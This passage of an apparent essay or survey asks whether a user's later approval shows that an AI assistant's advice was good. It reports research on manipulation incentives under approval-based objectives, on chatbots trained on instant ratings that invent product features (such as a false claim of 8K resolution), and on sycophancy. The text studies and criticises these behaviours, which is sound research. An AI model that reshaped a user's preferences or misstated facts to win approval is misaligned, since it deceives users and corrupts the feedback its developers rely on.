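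The approval rates don't transfer to Lena's case. They come from people whom doctors had judged seriously ill, and part of the change in their views may be recovery from the illness that made them refuse. Lena has no illness to recover from, so if she later approves, we can't assume that she has regained her judgment. The psychiatric figures don't measure how often doctors were right either, because Gardner and colleagues couldn't tell which admissions were mistakes and so couldn't estimate the rate of false endorsement. These studies also didn't follow similar people whom doctors had left at home.

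Civil commitment also has limits that an AI company would have to set for itself. Emergency detention lasted at most 72 hours in Virginia. In Pennsylvania it lasted at most five days, and longer detention required a hearing. A job acceptance gets no such review, and Lena may have sold her flat within three days.

People who object most firmly may be the least likely to change their minds later. Among the American patients who had seen no need for hospital, 72% of those who didn't feel coerced later changed their minds, compared with 44% of those who did. Of the committed patients who had said they didn't need hospital, only 39% later said they had needed it. Carpenter (1999) observed in *The Challenge to Psychiatry as Society's Agent for Mental Illness Treatment* that the thanks of patients who denied being ill, felt coerced and came in involuntarily mostly "remained theoretical". An assistant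 that relied on the overall approval rate would therefore be most overconfident about the users it had to override.

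## When the AI influences the person who will judge it

So far, most of what could distort Lena's verdict on the move happened without anyone planning it. She adapted to the city, had a daughter and forgot some of what she had given up. But her assistant talks to her every day, so it can also influence her verdict. If its training rewards her approval, it can earn that reward either by doing what she would want or by changing her until she approves of what it did.

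*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes how this could happen without malice. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it keeps encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She endorses what the assistant did, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

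### A model in which the judge can change

Engineers often describe an AI's choices as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function scores each step. The AI's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, is best if it produces the highest expected total reward. In the standard version the reward function stays the same, which amounts to assuming that the person's preferences do too.

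Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

- the states of the world, *s*, such as the city Lena lives in and how much she has saved
- the AI's possible actions, *a*, such as showing her a review or staying silent
- her possible evaluative states, *θ*, which include her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and anything else in her that affects how she judges what the AI does
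- a transition rule, which gives the probability of the next *s* and the next *θ*, depending on the current *s* and *θ* and on *a*
- a reward function for each *θ*, written *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; *θ*), where *s*′ is the next state

Because *a* appears in the transition rule, the AI can change *θ*. Each *θ* can also score any step, including steps from when the person was in a different evaluative state. Lena may score the day she signed the contract one way while she dreads leaving and another way once she loves her new job. If one policy is best under every *θ* that could arise, these differences don't affect which policy to choose. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which *θ*'s scores count.

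Suppose the AI acts *n* times. The person starts in evaluative state θ₀, is in θₜ at step *t*, and ends in θₙ. Let rₜ(θ) be the score that someone in state θ gives to step *t*. The AI could maximise the expected value of any of these sums, taken over all the steps:

| Objective | Sum | Whose scores count |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ rₜ(θ₀) | The person before the AI did anything |
| Real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ) | The person at each moment, judging that moment |
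| Final reward | Σ rₜ(θₙ) | The person at the end, looking back |
| Privileged reward | Σ rₜ(θ∗) | One specially chosen evaluator, θ∗ |

Final reward makes later endorsement the AI's goal, because Lena, two years later, scores everything that led up to her answer. CEV uses a form of privileged reward, as does an assistant that serves a fully informed Lena, whose evaluative state would be θ∗. Carroll and colleagues point out that no real person could be in an idealized state. Their model covers only evaluative states that a person could reach, so it would need to be extended to include an idealized one. The hindsight check uses θₙ as a stand-in for θ∗.

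### Why final reward favours manipulation

In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he stays as he was, or goes back to being so. Bob scores the AI's actions like this:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
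| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Under real-time reward, Bob's initial objection counts against the AI. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns 100, while doing nothing earns 30. So the AI earns more by manipulating Bob than by doing nothing when it has at least three steps.

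Under final reward, manipulation scores higher even over a single step. If the AI does nothing, Bob stays the same and gives that step 10. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he is a conspiracy theorist by the time he is asked, and he gives the step 100. The original Bob's score of −100 is not counted. If that score had been −1,000, manipulation would score higher under real-time reward only over 13 or more steps, but under final reward it would still score higher over one.

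The AI doesn't have to intend any of this. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every best policy makes the person's evaluative state develop differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing, even if the change is only a side effect.

An AI can also gain by making someone easier to please in general. In another of their examples, a person normally scores inaction 5 and influence 0, but after being influenced scores inaction 25 and influence 20. The person prefers inaction both before and after, but real-time reward favours influence because it raises every later score. Final reward has the same fault. Over three steps, the best policy is to leave the person alone twice and then influence them at the last step, for a total of 25 + 25 + 20 = 70, compared with 15 for doing nothing throughout. An assistant would be doing the same thing if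 it cheered Lena up on the morning of her interview with the developers.

Another example has exactly the same scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want while she is tired. Once she has exercised, she has more energy and wants the trainer to nudge her, even at times when she will be too tired to want it. Bob's case seems to support always trusting the original person, but many people would side with the energetic Diana. Carroll and colleagues allow that Diana may still have every right to be left alone. If the right answer is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, no formula that uses only their scores can give both answers. Developers would need to know something else about the two cases, such as what Bob learns from the videos or whether Diana hired the trainer.

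### What happens if the AI serves one fixed set of preferences

A developer might respond by letting only one version of the person judge the AI. Initial reward uses the person as they were at the start. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist then, the AI will keep him one, and if he somehow recovers, it will push him back toward conspiracy theories.

A fixed standard can also lead someone into a life they reject. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is living as a poet, he hates it. An AI that maximised initial reward would get him writing and keep encouraging him for ever, even though, as a poet, he would score each step at −10.

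Privileged reward gives the same result if the chosen evaluator shares Derek's ambition. Suppose a fully informed Derek would still want to be a poet, knowing how unpleasant he would find it. An assistant with a perfect model of his idealized preferences would then steer him into a life he regrets, and a hindsight check would count his regret as evidence against the model, even though the model is correct. A defender of full-information accounts could reply that an informed Derek would give more weight to his future misery. Perhaps he would, but his ambition isn't based on a mistake about how happy being a poet will make him, so more information needn't change it.

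Final reward doesn't protect Derek either. Its best policy is to encourage him at every step except the last. When the encouragement stops, he goes back to longing to be a poet, and he then approves of all the time he spent writing. Only this last judgment counts, even though he hated writing while he was a poet.

### The other objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The remaining four are attempts to prevent the AI from benefiting by changing the person:

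| Objective | How it works | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | The AI considers only the current step, as the person scores it now | It still favours influence that pays at once, such as a clickbait headline that later leaves the reader disillusioned |
| Natural shifts reward | The scores come from the evaluative states the person would have gone through without the AI | It still pushes Derek into poetry, because without the AI he would have kept his ambition |
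| Constrained real-time reward | The AI maximises real-time reward but may not alter how the person's evaluative state develops | In most of the examples, it permits only inaction |
| ParetoUD | Every evaluator must find the policy at least as good as inaction | It often permits only inaction |

They conclude that each of the eight objectives either encourages influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. The evidence is a handful of small examples with invented scores, and they acknowledge that readers may disagree about which influence is undesirable. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail with real people. A real developer would have to estimate the scores. But the objectives fail here even with scores that are known exactly, so better measurement alone wouldn't solve the problem.

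ParetoUD is the most direct attempt to avoid choosing between a person's different selves. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which requires a policy's expected total score to be at least as high as that of doing nothing, as judged by every evaluative state *θ* the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any *θ* without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues see this as generalising Pettigrew's suggestion that a nudge is acceptable if people judge it beneficial both before and after.

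The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's undecided, cook and teacher selves disagree about which career is best, but they all think that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. The AI is not allowed to show Bob conspiracy theories, because the original Bob would score three steps of that at −300 and three steps of inaction at 30. But the tired Diana can veto her trainer in the same way, so she doesn't exercise.

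This rule gives each reachable self a veto, so the more a person could change, the more vetoes there are. One possible Lena stays at home, marries an old friend and is horrified at the thought of having left. If her assistant followed the rule, this Lena alone could stop it from encouraging the move, however strongly the others favoured it. Consulting the fully informed Lena as well would only add another veto.

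The rule also treats inaction as special, and it may be unclear what counts as inaction. If Lena asks for advice and the assistant says nothing, its silence may affect her as much as an answer would. The rule's caution seems reasonable for deciding what an AI may do to someone who hasn't asked, but it is too strict for an adviser people have consulted about a hard choice.

### Endorsement as one limit among several

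Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, think rules like ParetoUD require the wrong thing. AI systems that people use every day will influence what they want, so developers should try to govern that influence instead of eliminating it. Their AI maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over time, within certain limits.

Later endorsement, called reflective endorsement, is one of these limits. The person's dissatisfaction when they look back may not exceed a threshold, *ε*, and it counts as high if they would by then prefer some readily available revision of what happened. The person therefore does compare what happened with alternatives, but only after the AI has influenced them. Bob the conspiracy theorist wouldn't revise anything, so showing him conspiracy theories would satisfy this limit.

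Other limits are supposed to catch cases like his. One is *bounded influence*, which compares the person's preferences under the AI's policy with what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance between the two at time *t*. The AI must satisfy two conditions:

- the sum of Δ(*t*) over the whole period is at most *B*, a budget for total influence
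- Δ(*t*) is at most *δ* at every time *t*

Kanwal and Tran describe *δ* as a limit on how fast preferences may change, but the formula limits how far they may be from the baseline at any one time, so a change of the permitted size could happen overnight. The budget *B* counts that distance again at every step, so even a small lasting change would eventually use up the budget. If Lena's assistant got her interested in gardening and she kept it up for thirty years, the assistant could break the rule.

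A more promising limit, *epistemic integrity*, forbids the AI from increasing the expected error in the factual beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would rule out conspiracy theories but allow an honest reminder that exercise usually makes Diana feel better. The limit can distinguish these cases because it uses information about people's beliefs that their scores don't contain. If Lena's assistant made her more wrong about the firm by showing her the cheerful reviews and leaving out the ones about staff turnover, the limit could rule that out too, even if she is now delighted to work there.

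The framework also limits how much conflict the AI may create between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. And when the AI is unsure what someone wants, it should give more weight to keeping their options open. This could matter for Lena, since an assistant that is unsure of its model should prefer advice that lets her keep her old job as a fallback.

Kanwal and Tran call this a sketch, and they don't specify how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, how to set *ε*, *B* and *δ*, or which baseline to use. They suggest that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. These choices could decide the result. For example, even honest advice that leads Lena abroad may count as a huge influence if the baseline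 is that she never hears about the job, but as almost none if the baseline is that she gets advice from a sensible friend.

The timing of the final judgment also matters. Derek would fail the endorsement test if someone asked him while he was still a miserable poet, but he could pass if the assistant stopped encouraging him shortly before. Kanwal and Tran mention that developers could require endorsement over a period of time, which would make that trick harder.

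### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

People also change a lot through education and friendship, and usually nobody objects, so the size of a change can't be all that matters. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, Nora Ammann argues that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others aren't. AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she treats these as two separate risks.

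For Ammann, the legitimacy of a change in values depends on how it comes about, not on whether the new values are better. Her provisional criterion is how far the person directs the change and could slow, stop or redirect it. She compares three people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and listens attentively for weeks until he appreciates the music. Another joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. A third sees a lot of jazz videos because a recommendation algorithm keeps suggesting them, a case Ammann finds hard to classify.

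This criterion helps distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. If Diana hired the trainer and can switch off the nudges whenever she likes, she has a good deal of control over what it does to her. Bob has much less if an AI feeds him conspiracy theories. Lena asked for advice and could have ignored it, which counts in the assistant's favour. But the assistant left out the reviews about staff turnover, which might have given her a reason to change course.

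An assistant can also prevent legitimate change, a risk that is easy to overlook because sticking to what someone already wants seems respectful. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants built around users' current preferences could anchor those users to values that are becoming obsolete and, if widely used, slow changes in a whole society's values. If Lena's assistant had treated her old fear of moving as permanent, it might never have mentioned the job.

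An AI has to make a similar distinction when people's answers change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses moral preferences that differ from one occasion to another. The AI should generally follow the later answers if they reflect better-formed preferences, but developers may want to ignore the change if the person has stopped considering all the information in front of them. Developers can't tell from the answers alone what caused the change.

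Even a legitimate change can make approval poor evidence about the model, as Lena's love for her daughter does. Evidence of manipulation is a reason to discount her approval, but a lack of such evidence isn't enough to make it informative.

### Approval as an audit and as an objective

Developers can use the question "do you approve of the decision?" as an *audit* or as an *objective*. In an audit, the assistant chooses its advice by some other standard, such as its model of what an informed Lena would want, and the developers ask her afterwards to see how well it did. When approval is the objective, the assistant chooses whatever advice it expects her to approve of. Final reward uses approval as an objective, and Carroll and colleagues consider it the most susceptible to influence of the eight objectives they compare.

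In the earlier example of 100 people who moved abroad, 90% approved if the model was right about them and 70% if it was wrong. Now suppose the developers train the assistant to maximise approval, and it learns to send cheerful reminders, praise people's courage and avoid mentioning home. Approval rises to 98% among people the model is right about and to 95% among the rest. (These figures are invented too.)

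| | Approval as an audit | Approval as an objective |
|---|---|---|
| People the model is right about | 60 | 60 |
| People who approve | 82 | About 97 |
| Probability that the model is right, given approval | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| People who regret going | 18 | About 3 |

The approval rate is much higher, but the model hasn't improved, and each person's approval is now almost no evidence about it. The developers also no longer hear most of the regret, which was more informative than approval. Training could improve the model as well, since giving people better advice is one way to win approval. But the developers can't tell from the approval rate alone how much of the rise came from better advice and how much from the reminders.

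The assistant could cause this problem without flattering or misleading anyone. People tend to be more satisfied with choices they can't reverse, so an assistant that optimised for approval could win more of it by advising Lena to resign outright, even though her employer would have held her job open. It could also favour whichever life she would adapt to most completely. Everything it told her might be true, and her approval would be sincere, but it would still have picked the option because she would approve of it, not because an informed Lena would want it.

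An audit can gradually become an objective even if nobody decides that it should. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommender systems that choose one video at a time, according to how long they predict the user will keep watching in that session. Such a system doesn't plan ahead, but if its owners repeatedly retrain it on new data from its deployment, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans for the long term. Similarly, developers could survey users of several versions of the assistant every few months and keep the version with the highest approval. They would then be selecting for influence on users' survey answers as well as for good advice, even though no version was trained on approval.

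The developers can't avoid this by ignoring the results, because then asking would be pointless. But they can look for the cause of a bad result before they change anything. If many users regret moving because they didn't know about the staff turnover, the developers should make the assistant show people all the reviews. That might lower the approval rate among those who go anyway, since they would know more about what they had risked. If the developers instead just trained the assistant to produce less regret, it might learn to keep the missing reviews hidden for longer.

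## What happens when AI is trained or judged on hindsight

Carroll and colleagues used invented scores to show that an AI could win more approval by changing the person who gives it. Other researchers have trained models on something close to later approval, or compared what users say about an AI's answers at first with what they say and do later. *Foresight feedback* is a rating that someone gives before seeing the consequences of an AI's output. *Hindsight feedback* is one they give after seeing the consequences, or a simulation of them.

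### Why instant ratings reward rosy answers

AI companies have trained many assistants by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. The raters usually give foresight feedback, because they judge an answer before anyone has acted on it.

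Liang, Hu and colleagues argue in *RLHS* (2026) that this goes wrong when the value of an answer depends on what happens next. The rater then has to predict the consequences, and the answer influences the prediction. Suppose Lena's assistant tells her that the firm abroad is a happy place to work. If she rates the advice that evening, she pictures two years in a happy office and gives it five stars. If the assistant had mentioned the staff turnover, she would have pictured something worse and perhaps given it three. Training on her ratings favours the first answer, whatever the firm is like. The model is then likely to invent or exaggerate good points and omit or play down bad ones, which Liang and colleagues call positive illusion.

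They express the problem formally. The conversation ends at step *k*, and the user's utility is a sum over the *N* steps that follow:

*U* = Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; *θ*)

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the world, *a*ₜ is what the user does, *θ* is the user's preferences and *r* scores each step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Foresight feedback estimates *U* from what the user believes when the conversation ends, and the assistant can influence those beliefs. Hindsight feedback can use a separate *world model*, which predicts what will happen once the user has acted. If the developers leave the conversation out of the world model's input, the assistant can't improve the predicted outcome by describing it more favorably.

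### Simulating the consequences

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing people to bad ones is unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. Their main experiment was about shopping:

1. A simulated customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one that has it. The chatbot can see the features of three televisions, but the customer can't.
2. The customer asks the chatbot questions, then buys one of the three or nothing.
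3. The world model works out the consequence, for example that the television doesn't have 8K resolution.
4. The customer, who now knows this, says whether this chatbot or a rival shop's chatbot gave better service.
5. The developers train the chatbot on many such comparisons.

The version with foresight feedback skips step 3. A large language model played the customer and supplied the outcomes. The experiment shows what each kind of feedback rewards, but the chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't show how often today's assistants mislead people.

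Because Liang and colleagues had written the customer's requirements themselves, they could calculate how well each purchase served the customer. They scored buying nothing as 0 and buying a product without the required feature as −1. If the product had the feature, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For instance, if the customer needs 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

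The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings and true utility both on a scale from −1 to 1. In online training, the chatbot keeps producing new answers and receiving scores for them, while in offline training it learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

| Feedback | Training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Online | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight | Online | 0.41 | 0.18 |
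| Foresight | Offline | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Hindsight | Offline | 0.35 | 0.18 |

After the chatbot was trained online on foresight feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, yet at least 71% of them must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed, because only such purchases score below zero. In one conversation from the offline version, the chatbot trained on foresight feedback told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although its listing gave no resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended a $1,438 television instead.

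The simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate. When the small chatbot model also served as the world model, it made more mistakes, but true utility after online training was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the world model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot can't learn to exploit them. The benefit also extended beyond shopping, the only kind of conversation used in training. On tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.50 after hindsight training and 0.43 after foresight training.

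### Two hundred real shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each of them a shopping task with a requirement to meet. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on foresight feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

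| | Foresight-trained chatbot | Hindsight-trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly identical, but their second ratings clearly differed. A company that collected only the first ratings would have thought the chatbots equally good. People's first ratings of the foresight-trained chatbot did not correlate significantly with how well their purchases had served them.

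This is good evidence for a very simple kind of hindsight. The median participant finished in under five minutes, with no time to adapt to a disappointing television or forget why they had wanted a better one. Participants spent none of their own money, and the researchers told them what to want. The experiment therefore isolates one benefit of hindsight, learning a missing fact. Lena's two years abroad would teach her many such facts, but they would also change her in ways that five minutes of shopping can't.

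### What the theorem assumes

Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much hindsight is enough. It assumes that a rater compares two courses of events and is more likely to choose the better one the larger the difference between them. The rater sees only the first *N* steps after the conversation. The probability that the rater prefers one course to the other is then the same as for someone who sees everything that will ever happen, except that the difference in value between the two courses may be off by up to

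*e* = γᴺ⁺¹ × (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) / (1 − γ)

where *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the highest and lowest possible scores for a single step. As *N* grows, *e* shrinks towards zero, so a rater with enough hindsight will choose almost exactly as someone with complete hindsight would. Ordinary RLHF corresponds to *N* = 0, where the possible error is largest.

How much hindsight is enough depends on how much the person cares about the distant future. Suppose each step is a month, each month scores between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.99. Lena's future can then be worth at most 100. After two years of hindsight, *e* is still about 78, because most of what matters to her may not have happened yet. After 20 years it is about 9. These are worst cases, since the second year of a job is usually some guide to the tenth. But if the main drawback of moving is that Lena isn't there when her father dies, and he lives for another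 eight years, nothing in her first two years might reveal it.

The theorem also treats the user's utility as fixed. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the AI can change *θ*, but in the theorem a single *θ* scores every step, including those after the AI has influenced the user. The theorem therefore rules out false endorsement of the kind Bob gives once he has become a conspiracy theorist. Hindsight feedback could work so well in the shop, when final reward failed so badly in Carroll and colleagues' examples, because the shopper's requirement was the same before and after the purchase and the chatbot had no chance to talk to the shopper in between. If it could have persuaded people that they didn't need 8K resolution, some of them might have been happy with the wrong television, and their second ratings would have rewarded it for persuading them.

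Even when preferences stay fixed, hindsight can miss a mistake. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $770 model and a $950 model both had adjustable racks, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said only the $950 one did, so the customer bought it. Its racks were adjustable, and nothing afterwards would have told the customer about the cheaper model. On the researchers' own measure, the purchase scored 0.81 instead of 1.

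The customer had what Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, which is limited information about how things turned out. They also tested "oracle" hindsight, which gives raters the full set of information, and this brought ratings even closer to true utility. A shop can provide oracle hindsight because somebody knows the features and price of every dishwasher, but nobody has comparable information about the life Lena would have had at home.

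Developers might simulate that life too. Liang and colleagues suggest combining their method with models of individual users, so that the simulated outcomes reflect what each person cares about. That could make an assistant's advice more useful. But if developers use the same model of Lena to choose the job and to simulate how she feels about it two years later, her simulated approval is only another prediction from the model they wanted to test.

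### Thumbs up for conversations people may regret

Real users also rate their conversations, sometimes after they have acted on the advice. *Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. The researchers used other Claude models to look for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

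Some conversations also showed signs that the harm had happened. Some users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies and had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions as a result. Others had sent messages that Claude wrote for them, often to a partner or relative, and felt that the words weren't really theirs.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025.

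| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Below average |
| Signs that the user had made value judgments that weren't their own | Below average |

The data support two conclusions much less firmly than the table suggests: that people like this kind of help until they act on it, and that hindsight then corrects them unless they have come to believe something false. Anthropic's own summary describes the result in similar terms, saying that the pattern "reversed" in cases of actual harm.

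The main problem is how the researchers identified people who had acted against their values. They couldn't see anyone's values directly, so they relied on remarks in the conversation, which often included expressions of regret. Someone who writes "I regretted it instantly" is unlikely to press thumbs up, so the method itself partly produces the low ratings. It wouldn't have counted a user who sent the same kind of message and was pleased with it, or who regretted it but never told Claude. The high ratings from people with false beliefs have a similar weakness, because the signs that someone had adopted such a belief included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which already praise the AI.

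The result for value judgments needs particular caution. The researchers found no cases in the 1.5 million conversations in which a user had actually made such a judgment, yet in their analysis of ratings they report that users rated such cases poorly. The rated conversations are a different sample covering a whole year, so they may include some cases, but without examples it is hard to know what those users disliked.

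The researchers also compared different conversations instead of asking the same people twice, so they didn't observe anyone changing their mind. Anthropic points out that people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out, so the sample probably has too many very good and very bad ones.

The users with false beliefs are still the most worrying group for anyone who relies on later endorsement. Some had lost money, damaged relationships or become isolated, yet most of those in the main sample expressed continued belief, not regret. In the conversations about persecution, users often built theories in which any evidence counted as confirmation. If someone believes that their friends are spying on them, losing those friends may strengthen the belief. A developer who waited for experience to correct such a person could wait a long time, and would meanwhile record the person's approval.

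Training on thumbs up could in principle make an assistant more likely to give disempowering answers. The researchers tested this indirectly with one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict which answers are better. Claude wrote up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, and the model selected the one it scored highest. The selected answers were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest. This model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it didn't show the apparent preference for disempowering answers found in the raw ratings, but it did little to discourage them either.

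### Asking the same people again

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026) asked the same people twice about their chatbot conversations, using a browser extension they built called BITE. The extension detects when someone consults a chatbot about one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, and asks them to rate the conversation. It then monitors their Gmail for a message that seems related, such as a hotel booking. When one appears, it shows them the earlier conversation and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

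Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. More than two thirds of the recorded conversations were about homework.

| Rating | Times it rose | Times it fell | Average change (5-point scale) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
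| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if nothing had really changed, and researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below .05. Only the fall in trust meets that standard. If the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one meeting it by luck would be up to about 23%.

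Clarity ratings fell 29 times and never rose, but the change wasn't statistically significant, probably because the test compared people rather than conversations. If four people lowered their average clarity rating and nobody raised theirs, the test gives a p-value of exactly .068. There were only eight participants, so a few of them could account for most of the changes.

All five ratings became less favourable, which fits the idea that first impressions are too generous. But the study had no comparison group that gave a second rating without having received a related email. High ratings may fall whenever people are asked again, and one participant said the repeated questions had made her more wary of the chatbot's flattery. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also acknowledge that an email is only a rough sign that someone has acted on the advice, and that they didn't measure how things turned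 out.

The interviews are more informative than the averages. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described. A colleague replied that the employer had repealed it, and the participant confirmed this with another source and lowered the rating. Another participant read several papers after getting an answer about a school project, then raised its ratings for relevance and accuracy. Both had learned something from a source outside the conversation. A third followed a chatbot's recipe that looked fine until she started cooking and had to turn to YouTube for help, though she didn't rate that conversation.

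### Weeks of advice and no complaints

Advice about personal problems may never produce evidence as clear as a failed recipe. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 British residents. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

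Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, since even their chats about hobbies contained suggestions. More than 60% of people had followed the advice even in the highest-stakes categories. Giving the AI personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

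Talking about problems lowered people's well-being for a while, and after two to three weeks they were doing no better or worse than those who had talked about hobbies. Someone who had followed the advice and now felt fine might well have given the AI credit. The control group casts doubt on that, because it shows how comparable people felt without the advice. A single user has no control group, just as Lena can't see how she would have felt at home.

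The advice may still have been useful, since a good suggestion about a cover letter may not affect someone's general well-being. Luettgau and colleagues also weren't testing whether people approved of the advice in retrospect. But if an AI company had only asked its users whether they had followed the advice and how they were doing, the answers would have looked encouraging.

*Sycophantic* AI, which agrees with users and flatters them, creates a larger gap between what people think of advice and how it affects them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people discussed conflicts in their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who used the sycophantic AI rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, but they were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict.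 This may be because the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. If Lena quarrelled with her father over the move and asked such an AI for advice, she might be very pleased with the answer and not phone him.

These people gave their ratings straight away, so we might hope that they would correct them over time. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested AI advice over three weeks. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day.

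People with the sycophantic AI consistently found their conversations more helpful than people with the neutral AI did, and were more inclined to act on its advice. They also felt increasingly understood by it, even though it remembered nothing between conversations. Yet they were less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. They seem to have been less satisfied because the AI made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did.

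The difference is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned this measure as exploratory, so other researchers should try to replicate the result. But if the difference is real, people would be very unlikely to notice it in hindsight. The researchers could detect it only by comparing groups, because a drop of a fifth of a point is too small for people to notice in their own social lives, let alone trace to a chatbot.

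In another of their experiments, 500 people talked briefly to all three AIs and chose which one they would like to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, often because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. So people can prefer the sycophantic AI even after trying the alternatives. Some may want company more than accuracy, and a developer can't tell from their choice whether they would still want that on reflection.

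Ratings of an AI can also change over time for reasons unrelated to how accurately it models the user. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The AI used information from earlier conversations or a questionnaire for some of them, and had no information about the rest. Changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed came more from repeated use than from this personal information. So if Lena's ratings of her assistant improve over the years, its developers can't assume that its model of her has improved too.

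### Which mistakes came to light

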